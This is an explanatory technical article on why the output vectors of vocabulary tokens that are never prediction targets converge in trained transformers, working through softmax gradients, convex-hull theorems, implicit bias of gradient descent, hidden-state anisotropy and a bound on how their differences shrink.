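# Why the unembeddings of never-emitted tokens collapse together in trained transformers

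## The output layer and the tokens it never has to predict

A large language model stores one output vector, called an unembedding, for every item in its vocabulary, including items that are never the right answer at any point in training. In trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, the unembeddings of these never-emitted tokens collapse: they end up pointing in similar directions, and in some models they become almost the same vector. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, measured a mean cosine similarity of 0.78 among the unused tokens of Gemma 3 1B, a small open-weight model from Google, against 0.09 among tokens in ordinary use. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two vectors at right angles.)

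### From hidden state to probability

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Before training a model, developers build a tokenizer, a program that cuts text into tokens from a fixed list called the vocabulary. In an example from the Gemma documentation's *Tokenizer* page, the sentence "Derinkuyu is an underground city." splits into eight tokens: "Der", "ink", "uyu", " is", " an", " underground", " city" and the full stop. Gemma 3's vocabulary has 262,144 entries.

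Each token enters the model's first layer as a vector, its input embedding. The layers work the vectors of the whole context into one final vector, the hidden state $h$. To predict the next token, the model takes the dot product of $h$ with the unembedding $u_i$ of every token $i$ in the vocabulary. The result is the token's logit, a raw score, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

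$$\ell_i = u_i \cdot h, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

In training, the target $t$ is the token that came next in the text. The cross-entropy loss at that position is $-\ln p_t$, which is small when the model gave the target a high probability. An optimizer then changes all the weights slightly to lower the loss.

A toy model has two-dimensional vectors and a vocabulary of four tokens: "city", "river" and two unused slots, A and B. After "an underground", its hidden state is (1, 2).

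| Token | Unembedding | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| city | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.718 |
| river | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.264 |
| A | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0.013 |
| B | (0, −1) | −2 | 0.005 |

If "city" is the target, the loss is $-\ln 0.718$, about 0.33. Training can lower it by raising the logit of "city" or by lowering any of the others, because all four appear in the softmax denominator.

Each token thus has an input embedding and an unembedding. Untied models keep these in separate matrices, while tied models use a single matrix for both, so any change training makes to a token's unembedding also changes its input embedding. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024), a survey of badly trained tokens in open-weight models, lists GPT-2, Command R and Gemma as tied, and Llama, Mistral and OLMo as untied.

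Most transformers normalise the hidden state just before the output layer. Layer normalisation shifts and rescales its entries so that they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. RMSNorm, the variant in Gemma 3, only divides them by their root mean square. Either way, a hidden state with $d$ entries has a length of about $\sqrt{d}$ before any learned scaling. Because this length is roughly fixed, a logit can become very negative only if the unembedding grows longer or points more directly away from the hidden state.

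Weight decay acts on the other factor in the product, shrinking every weight by a small fraction at each training step. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) gives the rule as $w \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,w - \eta\,g$, where $\eta\,g$ is the optimizer's ordinary step and $\lambda$ is 0.0001 in the paper's experiments. At that rate, a weight that received no other update would halve in about 6,900 steps.

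### Where never-emitted tokens come from

A never-emitted token is a vocabulary item that is never a target in the training loss. Current vocabularies contain such tokens, sometimes hundreds of them. Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, analysed them as an extreme case of rare words but called their existence "not realistic".

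Developers include some unused tokens on purpose. Every version of Gemma has 99 of them, which users can give a meaning when they fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data). Land and Bartolo counted 1,542 untrained special tokens in Jamba, an AI21 model with a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens.

Other unused rows exist because of hardware. Graphics processors multiply matrices faster when the dimensions are multiples of certain numbers, which is why *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary* (2024) uses only vocabulary sizes divisible by 128. Training software such as NVIDIA's *bridge.utils.vocab_utils* rounds the size up automatically, so that the matrix also splits evenly across several processors. GPT-2's tokenizer has 50,257 tokens, but Stollenwerk and colleagues train with 50,304 rows, so 47 rows correspond to no token. BigScience (2022) gave the same reason for the 200 "dummy" rows in the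 output matrix of BLOOM, its multilingual model. In *Why is config.vocab_size != tokenizer.vocab_size?*, the user Qubitium asked why the model DBRX had 75 more rows than tokens, and was told that the extra rows speed up multiplication and also leave space for special tokens that users may want to add.

Some tokens represent bytes that text never contains. Many tokenizers have a token for each of the 256 byte values, as a fallback for characters that lack their own token. Valid text in UTF-8, the standard encoding, uses only 243 of these values. Yergeau (2003), in *UTF-8*, rules out C0, C1 and F5 to FF. *BloombergGPT* (2023), the report on a language model for finance, describes adding tokens for 36 byte values that do not occur in The Pile, a large public training corpus. Even the byte token for an ordinary letter can go unused if the tokenizer always uses a separate token for that letter.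 Land and Bartolo found many such duplicates in Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral.

Building the tokenizer also leaves behind tokens that are seldom used. Byte-pair encoding, the usual method, repeatedly merges a frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new one and keeps the parts. GPT-2's vocabulary therefore holds both the username " TheNitromeFan" and the fragment " TheNitrome", which has little use outside the longer token. The problem is worse when developers build the tokenizer on one body of text and train the model on another. In the code model StarCoder2, a single file of Wordle solutions sorted by dialect produced several tokens for Swiss German words. Most of these leftover tokens are probably rare in the training data rather than absent, but it is hard to tell which without counts from that data. Land and Bartolo call the whole group "under-trained" and reserve "untrained" for tokens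 that clearly never occurred. *From Where Words Come* (2026) avoids the difficulty by choosing code models in which some unused entries are known beforehand, such as CodeGemma's reserved tokens and the empty rows above Qwen 2.5 Coder's vocabulary.

A token can also appear in every training text without ever being a target. Gemma's beginning-of-text marker appears only once, at the start of the input, so the model never has to predict it from an earlier position, unless the developers join several documents into one sequence and include the marker between them in the loss. Jamba's start marker shows clear signs of training as an input, but in Land and Bartolo's prompts the model never gave it a probability above about one in a hundred million. Masking tokens out of the loss has the same effect. Lazić and colleagues trained small models on logic problems and computed the loss only on the reasoning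 and the answer. The marker "Query" appears in the question of every problem, so it was an input thousands of times but never a target.

In an untied model, an input-only token's input embedding learns from use, but its unembedding is trained in the same way as that of a token absent from the data. In a tied model, the two kinds of token are trained differently, because an input-only token's shared vector also receives updates when the token appears in the input.

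Papers have no standard name for these tokens. Lazić and colleagues call them "unseen", or "unused" in the case of Gemma's reserved slots. Gao and colleagues call them "non-appeared", and Land and Bartolo call them "untrained". These words describe tokens that are missing from the data, so they don't fit a start marker that the model reads in every document.

The definition needs a small adjustment for Gemma 3. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes training by distillation, in which the target at each position is a set of probabilities from a teacher model instead of a single correct token. The procedure samples 256 tokens according to the teacher's probabilities and sets the target probability of all others to zero. A reserved token could therefore become a target only if the teacher gave it enough probability to be sampled, which should be very rare.

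### Two senses of collapse

Unembeddings collapse in direction when the cosine similarity between them approaches 1, and in distance when the Euclidean distance between them approaches 0. Either can happen without the other. The vectors (100, 101) and (101, 100) have a cosine similarity of 0.99995 but lie 1.41 apart, the same distance as A and B in the toy model, which are at right angles. If A and B both shrink a hundredfold, the distance between them falls to 0.014, but their cosine similarity is still 0.

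The difference matters because of a peculiarity of the softmax. Add the same vector $c$ to every unembedding, and every logit changes by the same amount:

$$(u_i + c)\cdot h = \ell_i + c\cdot h$$

The factor $e^{c\cdot h}$ then appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels and all probabilities stay the same for every hidden state. Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* on released models, including Gemma 3, where the shifted matrix reproduced the original predictions up to rounding error. Gemma 4 is an exception because it applies a tanh to its logits before the softmax, so the common term no longer cancels by itself. In a tied model, the shift is harmless only on a separate copy of the output matrix, because otherwise it would also move the input embeddings.

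Such a shift changes cosine similarity, which depends on where the origin lies, but not distance. Adding (5, 5) to all four unembeddings of the toy model moves A and B to (4, 5) and (5, 4), which have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Adding (0.5, 0.5) instead moves them to (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), which have a cosine similarity of −1. In both cases, the probabilities in the table stay the same and A and B remain 1.41 apart.

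If the whole vocabulary had drifted away from the origin, the cosines among ordinary tokens would be higher too. In Gemma 3 1B they are only 0.09, so any such drift must be modest relative to the length of those tokens' vectors. But the same drift would make up a larger share of a shorter vector, so it could raise the cosines among unused tokens much more if their vectors are short. The cosines alone cannot rule this out.

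Distances between unembeddings also depend on the choice of coordinates. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) describes a wider symmetry, in which applying any invertible linear map to the unembeddings, and a compensating map to the hidden states, leaves every probability unchanged. The simplest case is doubling every unembedding and halving every hidden state. In practice, normalisation removes much of this freedom by holding the hidden states to a given scale, but a distance still means little until it is compared with the distances between ordinary tokens in the same model. No such change of coordinates alters the difference between two logits, $(u_i - u_j)\cdot h$. When this difference is zero in every context, the model always gives the two tokens the same probability.

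### What needs explaining

The cross-entropy loss does not determine the position of the origin, but other parts of the training procedure do. Weight decay pulls every vector towards zero, and Kadav and colleagues show that among all shifted versions of an output matrix, the one whose rows average to zero has the smallest total size. The z-loss, a penalty on the softmax denominator that some developers add for stability, also changes when all the output vectors shift by the same amount, as *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) points out. When the model and training procedure favor some solutions over others that the data do not distinguish, the preference is called an inductive bias. Lazić and colleagues apply the term to the collapse itself.

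Collapsed and uncollapsed solutions can predict the training data equally well. In the toy model, moving A to (−10, 0) and B to (0, −10) puts them far apart and at right angles, and makes both so improbable that the loss on "city" falls to 0.3133. Moving both to (−5, −5) makes them the same vector, and the loss is the same to four decimal places. Exchanging the unembeddings of A and B would also leave the loss on the whole training text unchanged, because the data contain nothing about how the two should differ.

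Training starts from random weights, and random vectors with a thousand or more entries are almost at right angles to one another. Two never-emitted tokens therefore begin with clearly distinct unembeddings. The model could fit its data well if they stayed distinct, so why does training bring them together?

Every training step moves a token's unembedding, even if the token never occurs in the training text, because the token's logit is in the softmax denominator at every position. By contrast, in an untied model, only weight decay changes the input embedding of an absent token.

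## The push that never-emitted tokens share

Differentiating the loss gives the size and direction of this movement. At a position with hidden state $h$ and target $t$, the loss is

$$L = -\ln p_t = -\ell_t + \ln \sum_j e^{\ell_j}$$

Raising the logit $\ell_i$ increases the last term at the rate $e^{\ell_i}/\sum_j e^{\ell_j}$, which is $p_i$. If $i$ is the target, it also lowers the loss at the rate 1 through the term $-\ell_t$. Because $\ell_i = u_i \cdot h$, the gradient for the unembedding is

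$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i} = (p_i - \delta_{it})\,h$$

where $\delta_{it}$ is 1 for the target and 0 for every other token. Gradient descent, the simplest optimizer, subtracts this gradient times a learning rate $\eta$. The target's unembedding therefore moves towards the hidden state, and all the others move directly away from it.

In the toy model, the hidden state after "an underground" is (1, 2) and the target is "city". With a learning rate of 1, a single step moves the four unembeddings as follows.

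| Token | Probability | Step | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| city | 0.718 | +0.282 $h$ | (0.282, 0.564) |
| river | 0.264 | −0.264 $h$ | (−0.264, −0.528) |
| A | 0.013 | −0.013 $h$ | (−0.013, −0.026) |
| B | 0.005 | −0.005 $h$ | (−0.005, −0.010) |

In other contexts "river" is the target, and its unembedding moves towards the hidden state. The pulls and pushes on such a token balance once the model predicts it as often as it occurs. A and B never receive a pull. The push on them would stop only if their probability reached exactly zero, which the softmax cannot produce from finite logits.

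Without weight decay, the unembedding of a never-emitted token after $T$ steps of gradient descent is

$$u_i(T) = u_i(0) - \eta \sum_{s=1}^{T} p_i(s)\,h_s$$

The unembedding of a never-emitted token is its random starting vector minus a positively weighted sum of hidden states. The hidden states in the sum are the same for every never-emitted token, and only the weights $p_i(s)$ differ. The shared push is the part of the movement that these tokens have in common.

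### Why the push fades

Researchers use the term "common enemy effect" for the way all tokens except the target are pushed away from the same hidden state at each position. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, call this explanation incomplete because it leaves out the factor $p_i$. With that factor included, the gradients sum to zero across the vocabulary. In the table, "city" moves 0.282 toward the hidden state, and the other three tokens move away by the same total, most of it from "river". A plausible wrong token is thus pushed much further than one to which the model already assigns a very low probability.

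In a large vocabulary, the push on any one unused token is small from the start. If a model with 50,304 output rows begins with roughly equal probabilities, each row's probability is about 0.00002. Training lowers that probability further for rows that are never targets. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) reports a mean probability below 0.0000003 for padding rows.

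The push therefore weakens as it succeeds. Take the simplest case, in which the same hidden state recurs at every step and everything except one unused token's unembedding stays fixed. Each step lowers the token's logit by $\eta\,p\,|h|^2$. As long as $p$ is small, it is proportional to $e^{\ell}$, and the result is

$$\frac{1}{p(t)} \approx \frac{1}{p(0)} + \eta\,|h|^2\,t$$

If $\eta|h|^2$ is 1 and the probability starts at 0.01, the probability takes 900 steps to reach 0.001 and another 9,000 to reach 0.0001. The logit falls by 2.3 with each tenfold drop. It therefore falls with the logarithm of the number of steps, and the unembedding moves away at the same pace.

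### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a model has two equally common contexts, with hidden states (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5). The unembeddings of two never-emitted tokens start at a = (0, 0.4) and b = (0, −0.4), so they point in opposite directions and lie 0.8 apart. The first context pushes both along (−1, −0.5) and the second along (−1, 0.5). The vertical parts of these pushes cancel and the leftward parts add up.

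If both unembeddings move by (−2, 0), they end up at (−2, 0.4) and (−2, −0.4). Their cosine similarity rises from −1 to 0.92, but they are still 0.8 apart. Other shared moves give the following values.

| Shared move | Cosine similarity | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| none | −1 | 0.8 |
| (−0.4, 0) | 0 | 0.8 |
| (−1, 0) | 0.72 | 0.8 |
| (−2, 0) | 0.92 | 0.8 |
| (−10, 0) | 0.997 | 0.8 |

The tokens are as easy to tell apart at the output after the move as before it. In the context (1, 0.5), the logit of a exceeds that of b by 0.4 both before and after the move, so a remains 1.49 times as probable as b. Both become about 7.4 times less probable relative to the ordinary tokens. High cosine similarity among unused tokens therefore doesn't prove that the model has lost the differences between them.

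Because the push fades, many training steps separate the last rows of the table. If the ordinary tokens stay fixed, a move of 10 takes about 3,400 times as many steps as a move of 2. Most of the rise in cosine similarity comes early in training.

The context (1, 0.5) assigns a higher probability to token a than to token b, so it pushes token a slightly harder, which narrows the gap between them. The example ignores this difference and treats the two pushes as equal.

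In a space with many dimensions, the unembeddings of unused tokens start almost at right angles to one another. If each keeps an individual part of length $r$ and gains a common part of length $s$ at right angles to it, the cosine similarity between any two is about $s^2/(s^2+r^2)$. For this to produce the similarity of 0.78 found among Gemma 3 1B's unused tokens, the common part would have to be about 1.9 times as long as each individual part.

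### Two theorems about the endpoint

Gao and colleagues studied where the push eventually takes a never-emitted token. They held every parameter fixed except the token's unembedding $w$. With $M$ hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_M$, the loss as a function of $w$ is then, up to a constant,

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{n=1}^{M} \ln\left(e^{w\cdot h_n} + C_n\right)$$

where $C_n$ is the sum of $e^{\ell_j}$ over all other tokens in context $n$. They call a vector $v$ a uniformly negative direction if $v\cdot h_n$ is negative for every $n$.

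Their Theorem 1 states that if a uniformly negative direction $v$ exists, the optimal $w$ is infinitely long and is reached by moving along $v$ without limit. If $w = kv$, every term $e^{k\,v\cdot h_n}$ tends to zero as $k$ grows, so the loss tends to the average of $\ln C_n$. No finite $w$ can achieve this loss, because an exponential is always positive. The theorem also states that the uniformly negative directions form a convex set. If two vectors have negative dot products with every hidden state, so does any weighted average of them.

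Such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden states, the set of all their weighted averages, does not contain the origin (Theorem 2).

Suppose first that the hull contains the origin, so that $\sum_n \alpha_n h_n = 0$ for some non-negative weights that add up to 1. If a uniformly negative $v$ existed, taking the dot product of both sides with $v$ would give $\sum_n \alpha_n\,(v\cdot h_n) = 0$. But no term in this sum would be positive and at least one would be negative, so no such $v$ exists.

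For the converse, Gao and colleagues take the direction perpendicular to a plane through the origin that misses the hull. Here it is more useful to choose a specific direction, using the point $c$ of the hull nearest the origin. Every hidden state satisfies $h_n\cdot c \ge |c|^2$, because otherwise a small step from $c$ towards $h_n$ would reach a point of the hull nearer the origin. Hence $-c$ is a uniformly negative direction.

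In the two-dimensional example, the hull is the vertical line segment from (1, −0.5) to (1, 0.5). Its nearest point to the origin is (1, 0), so (−1, 0) is one of many uniformly negative directions. The vector (−1, 1.9) is another, with dot products of −0.05 and −1.95 with the two hidden states, and (−1, −1.9) has the same two values in reverse order. If one token moved to infinity along each of these two vectors, both tokens would satisfy Theorem 1, and their cosine similarity would be −0.57.

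Gao and colleagues argue from convexity that never-emitted tokens are likely to move together within a cone. In this example the cone is 127 degrees wide. The theorem identifies points that minimise the loss, but it does not show that training moves every token to the same endpoint.

### Which direction gradient descent takes

A result about logistic regression supplies the missing step. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied a weight vector $w$ trained on points $x_n$ with the loss $\sum_n \ln(1+e^{-w\cdot x_n})$. They assumed that some vector has a positive dot product with every point. Under that assumption, gradient descent with a small enough learning rate gives

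$$w(t) = \hat{w}\ln t + \rho(t)$$

from any starting vector. Here $\hat{w}$ is the shortest vector with $\hat{w}\cdot x_n \ge 1$ for all $n$, and the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The direction of $\hat{w}$ is called the max-margin direction, because among all directions it makes the smallest dot product with any point as large as possible.

Each point's contribution to the gradient decays exponentially with its dot product with $w$, so the points with the smallest dot products dominate as $w$ grows. The growing part of $w$ therefore becomes a positive combination of those points alone, a property that characterises the max-margin vector. The starting vector has a fixed length, so it becomes negligible relative to $w$.

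To apply this to a never-emitted token, set $x_n = -h_n$. The token's loss in context $n$ then becomes

$$\ln C_n + \ln\left(1 + \frac{e^{-w\cdot x_n}}{C_n}\right)$$

which is a logistic loss apart from the constants $C_n$. These constants change the remainder $\rho(t)$ but not the direction of growth. The max-margin direction is that of $-c$, the vector opposite the nearest point of the hull. In the example this is (−1, 0), so both tokens approach the same direction wherever they start, and their cosine similarity tends to 1.

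This is an application of the theorem with the hidden states and all other unembeddings held fixed. Soudry and colleagues also prove a version for the softmax in which all output vectors train together. It requires a single right answer in each context and output vectors that can separate the answers. The growing parts then form the smallest set of vectors satisfying

$$\hat{w}_{t_n}\cdot h_n \ge \hat{w}_k\cdot h_n + 1$$

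for every context $n$, its target $t_n$ and every other token $k$. Two never-emitted tokens appear in exactly the same constraints. Exchanging their vectors would therefore give an equally small solution, and since the solution is unique, the two vectors must be equal.

Real text often allows several continuations of the same context. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, extends the result to this case, still with fixed hidden states, and the same symmetry argument applies. The proof assumes that the output matrix can match the observed frequencies of the possible continuations while driving all other probabilities towards zero. This is guaranteed if the hidden states are linearly independent and have more dimensions than there are distinct contexts. Language models have thousands of dimensions but far more contexts, so the guarantee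 does not apply to them.

Actual training departs from these theorems in other ways too. The hidden states keep changing, while Soudry and colleagues apply their result to the last layer only once its inputs have settled. The gap between the current direction and the limit shrinks in proportion to $1/\ln t$ after $t$ steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. Weight decay of a fixed strength stops the growth, and both weight decay and the Adam optimizer generally lead to a somewhat different direction. The theorems show that a shared direction is the expected result of gradient descent, but not how close to it a given model will come.

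### Do the hidden states lie on one side of the origin?

Gao and colleagues argue that with layer normalisation, the convex hull almost certainly excludes the origin. After normalising a hidden state, the layer multiplies each entry by a learned scale $g_j$ and adds a learned bias $b_j$. The normalised entries have a mean of 0, so dividing each final entry by its scale and adding the results gives

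$$\sum_j \frac{h_j}{g_j} = \sum_j \frac{b_j}{g_j}$$

The right-hand side is the same in every context, so all hidden states lie on one plane. This plane misses the origin unless the right-hand side is exactly zero. Nothing in ordinary training forces it to be zero, and Gao and colleagues report confirming this empirically.

The argument shows that a uniformly negative direction exists, but not that it has much influence. For example, if the hidden states have 1,024 entries, all scales are 1 and the biases average 0.01, the plane lies only 0.32 from the origin, while a typical hidden state is about 32 long. An unembedding pointing in the uniformly negative direction would then need a length of 31 to lower its token's logit by 10 in every context. An unembedding pointing directly away from a particular hidden state would need a length of only 0.31 to lower the logit by 10 in that context.

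Many current models do not meet the argument's assumptions because they use RMSNorm, which neither subtracts the mean nor adds a bias (*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, 2026). *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* lists Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models as ending in an RMSNorm, and Gemma 3 also uses it.

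As *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) explains, the normalised vectors lie on a sphere, the learned scale stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, and a bias, if there is one, moves it. Without a bias, the ellipsoid is centred on the origin, so the architecture no longer keeps the origin out of the hull. Whether the origin lies inside the hull then depends on which parts of the ellipsoid's surface the model uses.

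If the hidden states were spread evenly over the surface, the condition would fail. Thrampoulidis cites a classical result that points without helpful structure can be separated only up to about two points per dimension. With 1,000 dimensions, that allows about 2,000 contexts, but training runs have billions. The condition can hold at scale only if the hidden states share a substantial component.

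Even then, a single contrary context can stop the drift. Suppose we add a third, equally common hidden state (−1, 0) to the two-dimensional example. As a and b move left, they become more probable in this new context, which pushes them back to the right. If the ordinary tokens are far more probable and carry equal weight in all three contexts, the pushes balance near (−0.35, 0) for both a and b.

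When the origin lies inside the convex hull of the hidden states, Gao and colleagues' loss has a single, finite minimum, because it is strictly convex and rises in every direction. The unembeddings of all never-emitted tokens then converge to the same point, although small probabilities can make this very slow. The condition in Theorem 2 therefore determines whether the unembeddings keep moving outwards and tend towards a common direction, or converge to a common point. Whether a training run of realistic length produces a strong common direction depends more on the average hidden state than on the exceptional ones.

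### The common component in hidden states

Transformers' last hidden states can share a component before any training. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed 2,000 random sequences into randomly initialised 12-layer GPT-2-style models. After the final normalisation, the last hidden states of different sequences had a mean cosine similarity of 0.46, whereas unrelated inputs should give a value near 0. If these vectors have equal length, their average is about 0.68 times as long as each one. The first training steps would then push the unembeddings of all never-emitted tokens strongly in the same direction.

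To find the cause, Li and colleagues built models that each used only one kind of layer. The mean cosine was about 0.0001 with attention layers, which mix information between positions, and 0.25 with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Feed-forward layers contain a nonlinear function that treats positive and negative inputs differently. ReLU, for example, sets negative values to zero, so its outputs have a positive average whatever the input, and the next matrix maps that average to a fixed direction.

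In a simplified network without normalisation, Li and colleagues prove that one ReLU layer raises the expected cosine between unrelated inputs from 0 to $1/\pi$, about 0.32, and that more layers bring it towards 1. With tanh, which is symmetric around zero, the expected cosine stays at 0. Attention cannot make the cosine positive by itself, but it amplifies one that is already positive, because averaging over positions preserves what the vectors share and cancels much of what differs. After one feed-forward layer, a simplified attention layer raised the cosine from 0.31 to 0.98, while a second feed-forward layer raised it to 0.49.

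The common direction also made the untrained models favor particular tokens. In the GPT-2-style model, the favorite token ranked first 58.5 times as often as the most frequent token in a uniform random draw. In 76 of 100 random initializations, the favorite token was the one whose unembedding had the largest dot product with the common direction.

The effect looks much weaker in an architecture closer to current models. In a small LLaMA-2 model, the favourite token ranked first for at most 0.09% of random sequences, compared with 2.6% to 6.75% in the small GPT-2-style model. LLaMA's feed-forward layers multiply two projections of the input. At initialisation this product is negative about as often as positive, which may be why a weaker common direction builds up.

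The initial bias may set the push's first direction, but training largely determines its later direction. Li and colleagues trained a model for one pass over OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and compared its responses to random inputs with those of the untrained model. Across the 50 hidden-state entries with the strongest initial bias, the correlations were small, though consistently higher than for a model that had started from different random weights.

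Trained models have common components too. *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2023) measured the mean cosine similarity between hidden representations in each layer of text, speech and image models. It was at least 0.2 in every layer of the speech models. Some vision models were exceptions, including MiT, whose representations had almost no common direction.

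Godey and colleagues conclude that the common component may be inherent to transformers, rather than created by rare and unused tokens through the loss. Text models that read and write single characters or bytes have few such tokens, so they should show much less of the component if those tokens created it. Yet two of these models, ByT5 and CANINE-c, had even higher cosines than the other character-level models. If the component is inherent, unused tokens respond to a direction that would exist without them, although they could still strengthen it.

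Godey and colleagues also found that in several models, layers with higher cosines did not reliably have a longer average vector. They take this as evidence against a simple drift of all representations in one direction. But the length of the average also depends on the lengths of the individual vectors, which vary between layers. The two measures agree for normalised hidden states, because the mean cosine over many vectors is then approximately the squared length of their average divided by the squared length of each vector.

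Lazić and colleagues held 100 tokens out of the logic problems and trained models with and without normalisation before the output layer. The held-out unembeddings became much more similar in direction than those of ordinary tokens, especially with normalisation. This happened even with weight decay set to zero, so weight decay is not necessary for a collapse in direction. Lazić and colleagues describe their normalisation as having an optional learned scale but no bias, so the collapse does not need the plane that layer normalisation's bias creates. These runs used a version of Adam, so they do not show how much the unembeddings would have collapsed under plain gradient descent.

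### A learned constant

Land and Bartolo interpret the shared direction as a constant vector that the model learns to include in its hidden states. They suggest that certain unembeddings point against this vector so that the model can give very negative logits, in every context, to tokens that are never correct.

Write each hidden state as $h = m + r$, where $m$ is the average hidden state and $r$ varies with the context. An unembedding $-km$ has the logit

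$$-k\,|m|^2 - k\,(m\cdot r)$$

and the second term averages to zero. With 1,024 entries and the mean cosine of 0.46 from the untrained GPT-2-style models, $|m|^2$ is about 471. Setting $k$ to 0.05 then gives an average logit of about −24, from an unembedding only 1.1 long. A strong common component thus allows the model to suppress a token with quite a short vector.

Layer normalisation with a bias provides an exact version of the same mechanism. Because $\sum_j h_j/g_j$ is the same in every context, moving an unembedding along the vector with entries $1/g_j$ changes its logit by the same amount in every context. RMSNorm does not guarantee such a direction, so the model has to produce the constant in its earlier layers.

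The gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state is $\sum_i p_i u_i - u_t$, so each training step also moves the hidden state away from the unembeddings of never-emitted tokens, in proportion to their probabilities. Once those unembeddings point along $-m$, this movement lengthens the common component, and that strengthens the push on the unembeddings. Both the push and this feedback weaken as the probabilities fall.

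GPT-J and Phi-2 have a separate bias for each token's logit, which could lower the logits of never-emitted tokens without moving their unembeddings. Under plain gradient descent, however, the bias would not reduce the unembeddings' movement much. A step that lowers the bias by $\eta p$ also moves the unembedding by $-\eta p h$, which lowers the token's logit in other contexts by about $471\,\eta p$ on average, given the numbers above.

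Land and Bartolo call their account of the internal representation a working hypothesis. A direct test would be to remove the average $m$ from a trained model's hidden states just before the output layer. If the hypothesis is right, the logits of never-emitted tokens should rise sharply relative to those of ordinary tokens.

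## Why the differences between them shrink

The distance between two of these unembeddings shrinks because the softmax pushes the more probable token's unembedding harder and because weight decay shrinks every vector, including the difference between any two. Lazić and colleagues prove a lemma that bounds the combined effect in a single training step. Pushing both unembeddings the same way raises their cosine similarity but doesn't bring them closer together.

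### The lemma and its proof

Lemma 4.1 applies to a softmax output layer on top of any network whose hidden states are no longer than some fixed length $r$. Normalisation just before the output layer guarantees such a limit. Gradient descent minimises the average cross-entropy over $N$ training positions plus the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k |u_k|^2$. The gradient of this penalty is $\lambda u_k$, so each step removes the fraction $\eta\lambda$ of every unembedding. (In Stollenwerk and colleagues' rule for weight decay, $\lambda$ alone was this fraction.)

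Let $i$ and $j$ be two tokens that are never targets, and let $\Delta = u_i - u_j$ be the difference between their unembeddings. The lemma states that

$$|\Delta(t+1)| \le \left(1 - \eta\lambda + \eta r^2 p\right)|\Delta(t)|$$

where $p$ is the highest probability that the model gives to either token at any training position.

The proof begins with the update for a single token. A never-emitted token is never pulled towards a hidden state, so

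$$u_i(t+1) = (1-\eta\lambda)\,u_i(t) - \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_n p_{i,n}\,h_n$$

Subtracting the same equation for $j$ gives

$$\Delta(t+1) = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\Delta(t) - \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_n (p_{i,n} - p_{j,n})\,h_n$$

The next step writes the difference between the two probabilities in terms of $\Delta$. Both have the same softmax denominator $Z_n$, so $p_{i,n} = e^{u_i\cdot h_n - \ln Z_n}$, and likewise for $j$. By the mean-value theorem, $e^b - e^a = e^c\,(b-a)$ for some $c$ between $a$ and $b$. Here $b - a$ is $\Delta\cdot h_n$, because $\ln Z_n$ cancels, and $e^c$ is some number $q_n$ between the two probabilities. Hence

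$$p_{i,n} - p_{j,n} = q_n\,(h_n\cdot\Delta)$$

The dot product $h_n\cdot\Delta$ has absolute value at most $r|\Delta|$, multiplying it by the vector $h_n$ contributes another factor of at most $r$, and $q_n$ is at most $p$. Each term of the sum therefore has length at most $r^2p\,|\Delta|$, and so does the average. Adding this bound to $(1-\eta\lambda)|\Delta|$ gives the lemma.

The proof uses only the hidden states from the current step, so the bound holds while the rest of the network is still changing. It also holds for stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small batch of positions.

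According to the lemma, the distance is certain to shrink when $r^2p < \lambda$. Lazić and colleagues describe this as the stage at which the model fits the data sufficiently well. The condition is strict in their logic experiments, where the hidden states have 1,024 entries and $\lambda$ is 0.001. Without learned scaling, $p$ would have to be below about one in a million at every position. Even with the largest vocabulary, of about 9,700 tokens, an untrained model gives each token a probability of about one in ten thousand, so the lemma doesn't establish whether the distance shrinks early in training.

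### A tighter bound

The last step of the proof allows for the possibility that the softmax term lengthens $\Delta$. The two equations before it rule this out for small steps. Substituting the expression for the probabilities into the one for $\Delta(t+1)$ gives an exact recursion:

$$\Delta(t+1) = \left[(1-\eta\lambda)I - \eta M\right]\Delta(t), \qquad M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n q_n\,h_n h_n^{\top}$$

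where $I$ is the identity matrix. For any vector $v$,

$$v\cdot Mv = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n q_n\,(h_n\cdot v)^2 \ge 0$$

so $M$ is positive semidefinite. Along each of a set of perpendicular directions, it multiplies vectors by a factor $\mu$ that is never negative and never more than $r^2p$. One training step therefore multiplies the part of $\Delta$ along such a direction by $1 - \eta\lambda - \eta\mu$. The softmax term and weight decay have the same sign, and both shrink the difference.

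Only a very large step can spoil this, by overshooting. If $\eta(\lambda+\mu)$ exceeds 2, the difference along that direction changes sign and grows. As long as $\eta(2\lambda + r^2p) \le 2$, the recursion gives

$$|\Delta(t+1)| \le (1-\eta\lambda)\,|\Delta(t)|$$

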